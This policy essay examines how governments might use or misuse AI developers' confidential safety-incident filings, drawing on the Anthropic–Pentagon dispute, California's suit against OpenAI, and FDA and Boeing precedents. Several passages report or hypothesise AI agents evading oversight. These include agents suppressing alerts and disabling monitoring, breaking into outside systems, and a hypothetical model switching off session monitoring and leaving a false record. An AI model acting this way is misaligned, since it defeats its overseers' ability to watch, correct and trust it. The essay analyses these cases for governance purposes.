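American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials by email that Claude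 wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act, the law behind President Biden's lapsed reporting scheme, to force it to comply. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

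Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked one designation and Trump's order (CBS News, *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*). In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it in public and hadn't given it a chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. Lin also thought the department's behaviour was inconsistent with a genuine fear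 of sabotage, because it had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a risk and had told the company "we are very close here".

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result on the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the risk of interfering with military purchases during an active conflict. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court upheld the designation on 25 September.

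The law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and read unclear parts of the law in the government's favour. They accepted that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. The majority thought the law didn't require Hegseth to show that Anthropic meant any harm, but the dissenting judge disagreed.

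Supporters of the Pentagon have a reasonable concern about depending on a vital AI supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates. The concern is a good reason to buy from another company, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to stop defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth first ordered.

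The case is still open. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that federal contractors relying on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption unless Anthropic wins.

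Confidential safety filings don't appear to have played any part in the dispute. The government first argued mainly that Anthropic could secretly access its models after the military had installed them. Lin found that once the government abandoned that claim, its only reason specific to Anthropic was a lack of "trust" because of the company's public criticism. Officials knew about Claude's refusals because a government agency was a customer, and about Anthropic's objections from negotiating with it. The dispute is therefore strong evidence that the state has powerful ways to pressure a developer and doesn't need secrets to use them.

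The dispute could still make companies less frank in private. Amodei explained the limits of Anthropic's models in emails to officials, and the government included those emails in the record it compiled to defend its actions. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that companies can't promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation. A company that reads the record might also hesitate to tell a defence official about a weakness it could keep to itself.

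The government kept information from Anthropic too. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received the department's formal determination, dated 3 March, on 19 March. Anthropic had already sued by then.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safeguards and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. It also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim depends on the SB 53 reporting system.

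Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation, IBTimes UK reports. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the penalties would total at most $400,000. The court orders and the loss of profits could cost OpenAI far more. No court has ruled on the claims.

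Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This makes the other incidents sound more like the attack than the complaint establishes. OpenAI reported the 80 incidents itself, and IBTimes UK notes that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI gave the figure to the office that was investigating the company, not to OES, the agency that receives SB 53 reports. The complaint says OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Some details of the lesser-known incidents may come from those messages.

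Most of the case seems to rest on public material, since OpenAI had already published a detailed report on the July attack. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, Bonta also cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research on how hard it is to supervise more capable models. His claim that OpenAI misled people depends on what the company had told them.

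Supporters of confidential filing can therefore point out that publishing also gives the government information it can use against a company. If OpenAI's frankness in August has made it easier to sue, that is a real drawback of disclosure.

But public information also helps people judge what the state does with it. OpenAI complains that the suit singles it out. Because Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins, readers can take that complaint seriously and ask why Bonta has sued only OpenAI. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that he said in September that his office was examining both companies. If both had reported only in confidence, the public wouldn't have known to compare them. Bonta also couldn't offer to keep the Hugging Face attack quiet in return for a favour, because it was already public.

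Because the figure was private, Bonta could decide when and how to release it. He released a total without a full list, so readers can't tell how many of the incidents were serious. There is no sign that he used the figure to bargain. He put it in a complaint, so OpenAI can contest it in front of a judge, which it couldn't do if he had only mentioned it in a private meeting. Public disclosure can help the state sue about as much as confidential reporting does, but it gives officials much less to bargain with in private.

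### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, is also investigating AI developers. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the inquiry covers Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so that disclosure can't have prompted it.

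The FTC normally investigates in private, which protects companies that have done nothing wrong but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials use secrets fairly. An industry-wide investigation is less likely to be a punishment for one company's opinions than the Pentagon's designation was. But if the FTC collects confidential documents from every developer and then sues only one, outsiders will have little basis for judging whether that company behaved worst.

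### When pressure becomes illegal

American law forbids some kinds of informal pressure. The leading recent case, *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), concerned New York's Department of Financial Services, the agency that will receive incident reports under the state's RAISE Act. The gun-rights group alleged that the department's head, Maria Vullo, told executives of the insurer Lloyd's in a 2018 meeting that she would be less interested in pursuing breaches of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

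The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if the allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they can't punish or suppress its views by threatening to use their powers. To distinguish persuasion from a threat, the Court considered the official's words and tone, whether she had power over the listener, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned adverse consequences.

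An official who had read a developer's incident report could make the same kind of offer. The *Vullo* decision would help a company that could prove this, but it protects speech, so an official who demanded early access to a model, or a lower price for the army, might not violate it. Anthropic's First Amendment claim in California succeeded because the company had argued with the government in public. A company that had refused quietly would have had a weaker claim.

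Federal extortion law also has a gap. In *Wilkie v. Robbins* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the law doesn't apply to federal officials who try to obtain property solely for the government's benefit. An official who threatened a developer to get its model for the army might therefore not have committed that crime, though he could go to prison if he did it to enrich himself.

Suing is also difficult for a company with a secret to protect, because the lawsuit may reveal it. A company may not win damages even if the court agrees that the conduct was illegal. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim because the law hadn't been clear enough in 2018. Officials who do the same thing now will find that defence harder to use.

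### Limiting what officials can do with a filing

Tax returns are a useful precedent, because the American government has long held sensitive information about most Americans. In 1972 President Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the Internal Revenue Service, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters refused. Congress tightened the confidentiality of tax returns in 1976, partly in response to such abuses. This history doesn't prove that anyone will misuse AI companies' confidential filings, but it gives a reason to worry.

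A law could bar agencies from using a report to punish the company that filed it, as CIRCIA largely does for cyberattack reports. This would remove much of the threat of investigation, but it could also let a guilty company protect itself by reporting first. Even if prosecutors could still use other evidence, they would have to show that it didn't come from the report, which can be difficult. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress under a promise that prosecutors wouldn't use his words against him. An appeals court set aside his convictions in 1990 because the testimony might have influenced witnesses.

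A bar that covered only fines and lawsuits would also miss the contract and export decisions that hurt Anthropic. But covering every decision would go too far, because the army would have to ignore a report that a model was unsafe when deciding whether to buy it. A better rule would let officials use a report to deal with the danger it describes, but not to punish the company or gain an advantage in unrelated negotiations. Courts would still have to decide what counts as unrelated, and a determined official could usually invent a connection.

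Legislators could also set in law the criteria for acting on a report. This matters more if California adopts the November report's recommendations, which would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The power to shut down a company's main product would be a much stronger threat than a $1 million fine. If the law listed the conditions for a shutdown and required officials to give written reasons, a company could show that those conditions hadn't been met.

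Written criteria are less flexible, because legislators can't list dangers that nobody has imagined. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident left out the breach that now worries the state most. Criteria also need courts that will enforce them. The law that the D.C. Circuit applied to Anthropic sets out a procedure, but the court upheld Hegseth's decision even though the 17 former officials argue that he announced it first and supplied the reasons afterwards.

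An agency could inexpensively log everyone who opens a filing, with the date and the reason. If the government later issued an export order against the company, investigators could check whether the officials behind it had read the company's report, and when. American tax law already makes it a crime for officials to look at returns without authorization. But a log can't record what one official tells another over the phone, and too much scrutiny might discourage staff from reading reports they need to understand. Logging works best if few people have access.

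A company should also have the right to publish its own filing, apart from details that would help attackers. SB 53 leaves companies free to do this. An official can't blackmail a company with information it is willing to publish, and the company can show the public what officials knew when they acted. But companies will choose to publish the filings that make them look good, and the right is least useful to those most exposed to blackmail, the ones with secrets they can't bear to publish. A law could help by setting a date after which the agency must publish a redacted version of every report. An official could then offer only to delay disclosure, though some companies might report less if they knew their reports would be published.

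## How filings travel to defence and intelligence agencies

Limits on how one agency may use a company's filing protect the company only while the filing stays with that agency. In California, the Office of Emergency Services (OES) can pass an incident report to the federal government, which includes the armed forces and the intelligence agencies.

Suppose a developer asks an unreleased model to look for flaws in the software that controls pumps at water plants, and the model finds a way to take over a common make of controller. A week later, staff discover that the model also switched off the monitoring of its session and left a false record of what it had done. The company decides that this deception materially increases catastrophic risk, so it sends OES a one-page report that describes the hidden session and the flaw.

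The two or so people who handle these reports at OES probably know little about water controllers, so they forward the page to CISA, the federal agency that helps utilities defend themselves. CISA warns the manufacturer and also tells the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, because military bases have water plants too. The NSA protects American military networks and also breaks into foreign ones. One of its analysts notices that the flaw would also give access to water plants abroad, and that a model able to find it could probably find others. A month later the Pentagon asks the company for an unrestricted version of the model. The company may never learn what prompted the request.

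### What SB 53 leaves open

Every step in this example is legal under SB 53. The text on CounselStack gives the Attorney General the same power to share incident reports, and it doesn't limit which federal agencies may receive them. Officials must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but national security concerns could lead an official to send a report as easily as to withhold it.

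SB 53 doesn't require OES to tell the company that it has shared a report. It doesn't limit what the recipient may use the report for or whether they may pass it on, and it doesn't require anyone to log where the copies go. Personal privacy isn't among the risks that officials must consider, though a report might name a user or an engineer. The law's penalties apply only to developers, so an official who failed to consider those risks would not be penalised under it.

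Under California's general public-records law, the state can still refuse requests for a confidential record after OES shares it with an agency that agrees to keep it confidential. This gives OES a reason to seek that agreement from federal agencies, but the agreement wouldn't stop them from using the report. California's exemption also doesn't bind federal agencies, which would have to rely on an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act to refuse a journalist's request. A developer might find that exemption harder to invoke, because the promise of confidentiality came from California rather than the agency holding the report.

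The same clause covers employees' reports to the state about danger, and it doesn't require officials to remove an employee's name before sending a report on. An engineer's complaint to the Attorney General could reach the Pentagon, which may be one of the employer's customers.

The clause doesn't mention the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers file every three months. When a law lists the documents that officials may share, courts often infer that officials may not share others. SB 53 also requires OES to limit access to reports related to internal use to personnel with "a specific need to know". OES should therefore keep the summaries to itself. But the law doesn't expressly forbid sharing them or require the personnel to work for OES, so a federal official could claim a need to know.

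The report on the water controller is harder to classify. It is an incident report, which OES may share, but it also concerns internal use, so the need-to-know rule seems to apply. The Legislature could clarify in one sentence which rule governs such reports.

### Europe's confidentiality rule

Unlike SB 53, the European Union's AI Act has a purpose limit. Under Article 78, authorities may ask only for data they strictly need to assess risk and exercise their powers under the Act. They must protect the data against hackers and delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if those regulators have agreed to adequate confidentiality. If the developer in the example had reported to the AI Office, a European official who wanted to use the report to look for a military model to buy would struggle to show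 that this served the purpose for which the office received it.

Article 78 still lets authorities exchange information and issue warnings, for example about a flaw in water controllers, and it doesn't override duties under criminal law to provide information. The larger gap is national security, which the Act leaves to the member states. A French or German intelligence service works under its own country's law, and Article 78 might not stop it from obtaining a report that a national authority already holds.

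### The Super Intelligence Force

Since October 2026 the American government has wanted these reports directly from the companies. On 29 September six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, signed an accord at the White House. It commits them to internal monitoring, outside reviews and board oversight, but creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). President Trump called it "morally binding". These commitments mainly inform a company's own directors and auditors, rather than an agency.

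On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

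Five days later the Force told AI companies that they must disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. Anthropic had informed the State Department the day before about the visa applications its models had submitted. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the Force described reporting as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

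The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It put Michael in charge of building a system through which developers would warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A White House account of the meeting mentioned no new laws or rules. Michael works for the department that threatened Anthropic, one of its suppliers, in February over the company's limits on military use. He is now designing the system that would receive Anthropic's most sensitive reports.

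A day later, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten practices for companies that train and test AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the definition applies even if nobody outside the company is affected. The Hugging Face intrusion and the visa applications would both qualify, though California's definition probably doesn't cover them.

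According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should share control incidents and near misses with the body that tests frontier models, formerly called CAISI, and with an NSA centre. Companies should also tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. All of this is voluntary, although the Force had described reporting as an obligation a week earlier. Companies must still meet existing legal duties, such as reporting cyberattacks.

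A developer deciding whether to report therefore has to guess what happens if it doesn't. The Force can't fine anyone, but its members and partners can. Kupor said in an interview that the Force would coordinate with the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI*. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the Justice Department has since created its own task force, which includes the FBI and is the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Unless Michael's system includes a rule against it, a company's account of what went wrong could pass from the Pentagon to the FBI, or to investigators at the FTC, whose chairman helps lead the Force.

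In November the administration also began to offer incentives. At a meeting on 12 November, officials urged agencies to limit legal liability over cyber incidents for 12 months, and possibly longer. Accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic article relaying a Bloomberg report, describes the relief as a way to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes it as protection for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed.

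Geller's version fits better with the Reuters account in The Standard's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, which mentions providers of critical infrastructure such as banks and energy companies. If Geller is right, the water company in the example could report an attack with less fear, but the developer whose model found the flaw would get no protection. Even if developers do benefit, a 12-month pause protects them poorly, because an agency could keep a report and act on it once the pause ends. CIRCIA protects the report itself, which would be more reassuring.

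Michael said at the same meeting that he was making progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. The White House met the accord's signatories again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The article gives no date for reports to the government.

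Michael's standards could also change what California receives. SB 53 lets OES accept a federal standard in place of its own, and a guidance document can serve as that standard if it is strict enough and aims at catastrophic risk. The October practices probably don't qualify, because a control incident excludes harm directed by an outsider, such as a criminal using a model to build a weapon. A broader standard might qualify, and if every developer opted in, OES would have nothing to include in its annual count. Developers who opted in would violate SB 53 if they broke the federal standard, so a voluntary standard would gain legal force in California.

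### A law designed for onward sharing

Congress has already written detailed rules for security information that passes from private companies to the Pentagon. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies send the government "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a hacker's server or a method of getting past a login. The main channel is a system at the Department of Homeland Security, which automatically forwards the indicators to the Defense, Justice, Treasury, Commerce and Energy departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

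The 2015 Act limits what these recipients can do with the information. They may use it to protect computer systems, identify threats and flaws, and deal with specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm. They may also use it to protect children from serious threats and to prosecute certain crimes, including fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. They can't use it to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities. Before sharing the information, the company must remove personal information unrelated to the threat. In return, the Act protects the company from lawsuits over the sharing and exempts the information from public-records requests.

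The 2015 Act would let the NSA warn military bases about the flaw in the water controller. Buying an unrestricted model isn't a use the Act permits, so an official who used the report for that would be breaking the law. But identifying "a security vulnerability" is a permitted use, and the Act doesn't require agencies to discard what they learn about the flaw. The Act probably covers only part of an AI incident report, because the flaw is a threat indicator but an account of how the company trained the model probably isn't.

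Civil liberties groups opposed the law in 2015 because they expected it to feed private data to the NSA. The inspectors general of the seven agencies, who are their internal auditors, must jointly review the scheme every two years. Their published reviews have been broadly reassuring about how agencies handle the information, but they exposed a bigger problem, which was that companies and agencies shared too little of it. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through the department's automated system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022 and the number of participants had more than halved, so legal protection evidently wasn't enough to make people use the system. One cause of the decline was that a major federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns.

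The Act has also lapsed twice. It was due to expire on 30 September 2025, and the latest extension keeps it in force until 11 December 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want its liability protections extended through 2035. The House has passed a defence bill that would do this, but the Senate hadn't begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Information that a company shared before an expiry keeps its protection. An AI reporting law should copy that rule, so that developers don't have to worry about losing protection for past reports if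 Congress fails to renew the law.

### Who can respond, and what else they could do

Security agencies may be the only ones able to deal with some AI incidents. If someone copies a model's weights, OES can't tell whether the thief works for a foreign government, but the FBI and the NSA might. Both agencies also have contacts abroad, so they could have warned Australia about OpenAI's models in June if they had known. Hoefer also argues that collecting reports, including those of near misses, would show which controls fail repeatedly and which alarming behaviour rarely leads to harm.

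The agencies would also learn which companies have the most capable models and what those models can do. Unlike a report on a bridge collapse, a report that a model broke into a well-defended network shows that the model could be useful as a weapon. More candid and detailed reports are more useful both for improving safety and for identifying such models.

Governments have previously used warnings about software flaws to attack others. In 2013 unnamed American officials told Bloomberg that Microsoft gave intelligence agencies early notice of flaws in its products, which let the US government exploit those flaws in software sold to foreign governments. The officials added that Microsoft didn't ask how the agencies used the warnings.

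Since September 2021, China has required companies to report newly discovered software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concluded in 2023 that the ministry shares these reports with part of the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft thought the rule probably explained why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, though the hackers may simply have become better at finding them. American law limits officials more than Chinese law does, but on paper the Chinese rule looks like an ordinary safety measure.

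Even an agency that uses a flaw only against foreign enemies can endanger its own public. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years because it was useful for spying, according to *The Washington Post*. Someone obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. Within weeks, a computer worm called WannaCry used the tool to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts. The NSA had warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March, but many hospitals hadn't installed it.

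No public evidence shows that an American agency has used an AI developer's incident report to attack anyone or to obtain a model. The federal reporting system is too new for much evidence either way. But most of the benefit of sharing doesn't require sending everyone the whole report. In the water example, each recipient needs only part of it.

| Part of the report | Who needs it to prevent harm | What else an agency could do with it |
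|---|---|---|
| The flaw in the controller | The manufacturer and water companies, through CISA | Break into water plants abroad |
| How the model evaded monitoring | Other developers and the federal centre that tests models | Hide its own software from monitoring |
| The model's name and abilities | The federal centre that tests models | Ask for the model or order the company to supply it |
| How long the company took to notice | The office that enforces the law | Gain an advantage in an unrelated negotiation |

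OES could send CISA a description of the flaw on the first day without naming the model. Splitting a report takes time, and a two-person team might do it badly, for instance by removing the detail the FBI needed to see that a foreign service was involved. An agency that wanted more could ask for it and give a reason, which OES could record.

Intelligence agencies already use a suitable restriction for their own secrets. Recipients can't pass on a document marked "originator controlled" without permission from the agency that produced it. California could refuse to send a report unless the recipient accepted a similar condition, agreed to use the report only to deal with the danger it describes, and let OES tell the company within, say, 60 days. The policy would need an exception for emergencies, and a federal agency might refuse the terms.

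California's conditions also wouldn't apply to reports that companies send directly to the federal government. Federal officials could get the same facts by asking the developer, or perhaps by ordering it to answer under the Defense Production Act, as the Biden administration did. The conditions would therefore matter more in Michael's system, and he can add them without waiting for Congress. But an administration can drop its own conditions, so Congress would have to pass a law to make them last.

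## Whether secrecy lets companies capture their regulator

Critics of confidential filing also worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. A company has a reason to complain if an official threatens to use its secrets against it, but nobody complains if the official is too lenient, because the company is content and the public doesn't know what it filed.

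### Why a closed file helps

Suppose a developer tells California's OES in its quarterly summary that the software monitoring its internal coding agents missed some forbidden actions, and calls this "a known limitation". The official who reads it has only the company's figures, so she phones its safety team, which she has talked to every quarter for two years. She can't show the summary to an independent engineer, who might think the limitation is serious. She asks no more questions, and a year later she takes a better-paid job at the company.

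An official who reads a company's confidential safety summary may adopt its description of a risk as the state's view without being bribed. She may be right to do so, but outsiders can't judge whether she is. If the summary were public, she would still depend on the company's figures and could still take a job there, but someone who thought she was wrong could tell her or a newspaper.

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Industries benefit when the state keeps out new competitors or fixes prices, for example. He thought voters lose because each favour costs them too little to be worth investigating. If a lenient decision saved a developer $50 million but cost ten million people $6 each, it would do more harm than good, but nobody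 would spend more than $6 to find out about it. A newspaper can get around this problem by investigating on behalf of all its readers, but only if it can see the records.

Stigler expected politics to respond better to ordinary citizens when information became easier for them to get. Secrecy makes it harder to get, so his theory predicts that regulators will do companies more favours when files are confidential, although he didn't discuss confidential files. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article didn't use the phrase "regulatory capture".

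Later writers have described capture that needs no bargain between officials and industry. The law professor James Kwak called one kind "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share an industry's views because they identify with its people, admire them or know them socially. Confidentiality makes this more likely, since the company's staff are often the only people with whom an official can discuss the information.

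Publishing an agency's files can test whether secrecy let it be lenient. If so, the agency should become stricter after publication, even though it has learned nothing new.

### The reports surgeons couldn't see

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept millions of reports of medical device injuries and malfunctions out of its public database for almost two decades. According to KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, the reporting programme began in 2000 to cut paperwork. About 15 people had to review thousands of reports each month. Larry Kessler, an FDA official at the time, found the repetition "mind-numbing" and proposed that manufacturers instead send spreadsheets of certain well-known problems every quarter, half-year or year.

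At first the programme covered only a few devices, and the FDA published the list. It later grew to about 100 devices, and the list was no longer public. From 2016, at least 1.1 million incidents went into the internal database. Deaths still had to appear in the public database, but the FDA created other exemptions that let companies report hundreds of deaths in a single filing. Robert Califf, the FDA's deputy commissioner and then its commissioner between 2015 and 2017, said he had never heard of the programme.

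Surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, were among the exempt devices. After one locked up during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched the public database and found nothing. He surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two thirds had seen a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports.

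The secrecy also distorted competition. Medtronic, the market leader, used the exemption for staplers until July 2017, while Ethicon, the other major manufacturer, said it had never used it. A hospital comparing the two companies' public records would have underestimated Medtronic's problems. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, told KFF Health News that sales representatives could print out the public reports and ignore the rest.

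Soon after journalists exposed the programme, the FDA began a review of stapler safety, and in June 2019 it published all 5.7 million hidden reports (Lupkin, 2019). The FDA counted more than 110,000 stapler malfunctions and injuries between 2011 and 2018, over half of them not previously public, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *56k surgical stapler malfunctions were hidden from public*. In October 2021 the FDA put staplers in a category with stricter oversight and issued new safety guidance. Nearly half a million of the hidden reports concerned breast implants, and patients who sued the manufacturer Allergan cited its heavy use of the programme, KFF Health News reported.

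The FDA had the stapler reports all along. One of its officials, S. Lori Brown, wrote in 2004 that stapler deaths were a "reason for concern", and that manufacturers had filed more than 5,100 reports in the programme's first 28 months. The agency tightened its rules 17 years later, after the reports had become public. This fits the prediction that secrecy lets regulators stay lenient, though publicity wasn't the only cause. The FDA had revoked most exemptions in 2017, and staplers lost theirs in February 2019, when reporters were already asking questions.

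It is harder to say that manufacturers had captured the agency. The FDA maintained that the programme let it review reports more efficiently without sacrificing quality, and Kessler's original reason was sensible. But the programme suited both sides and grew for years with nobody outside to question it. The FDA could have kept the details confidential and still published the number of reports for each device, and a surgeon who knew that 10,000 had arrived in a year would have asked to see them.

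### What Boeing left out

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, had approved the plane in 2017.

The FAA lets some Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, check designs on its behalf. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that some of these representatives knew things about the plane that the agency didn't.

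| What Boeing knew | Since | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic" | 2012 | Nothing, as far as the committee could find, though at least four representatives knew |
| A representative had asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | 2015 | Boeing didn't pass on the concern |
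| Boeing had redesigned MCAS to move the plane's stabilizer more at low speed | March 2016 | The officials who let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual learned of the redesign only after the first crash |
| An alert for disagreement between the sensors didn't work on over 80% of the planes | August 2017 | Boeing didn't acknowledge the fault until after the first crash |

Boeing had a strong financial reason to play down MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots switching from the previous model. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because, according to the minutes of their meeting, calling it new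 might mean "greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as critical to safety.

The committee's staff blamed the FAA's poor oversight on regulatory capture. Their best evidence is that FAA managers had overruled the agency's engineers at Boeing's request, including on the lightning protection of another aircraft. In an FAA survey, 49% of the employees who responded thought the agency wouldn't address safety concerns. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the approval had followed the rules, and the staff accepted that in some cases the representatives had broken no rules by staying silent.

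However, much of the failure came from Boeing concealing information from the regulator. Opening the FAA's files wouldn't have revealed the test pilot's ten-second response, because Boeing had apparently never reported it. Revealing it would have required a duty to give the FAA the results of specific tests. Secrecy towards outsiders did harm because the manual left out the system, and pilots who have never heard of a system are badly placed to notice that it is dangerous or to object to its design.

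SB 53 gives developers similar discretion. The company writes the summary of its internal-use risks and decides what to call each problem. OES has no right to inspect the tests behind the summary.

### Signs in AI policy

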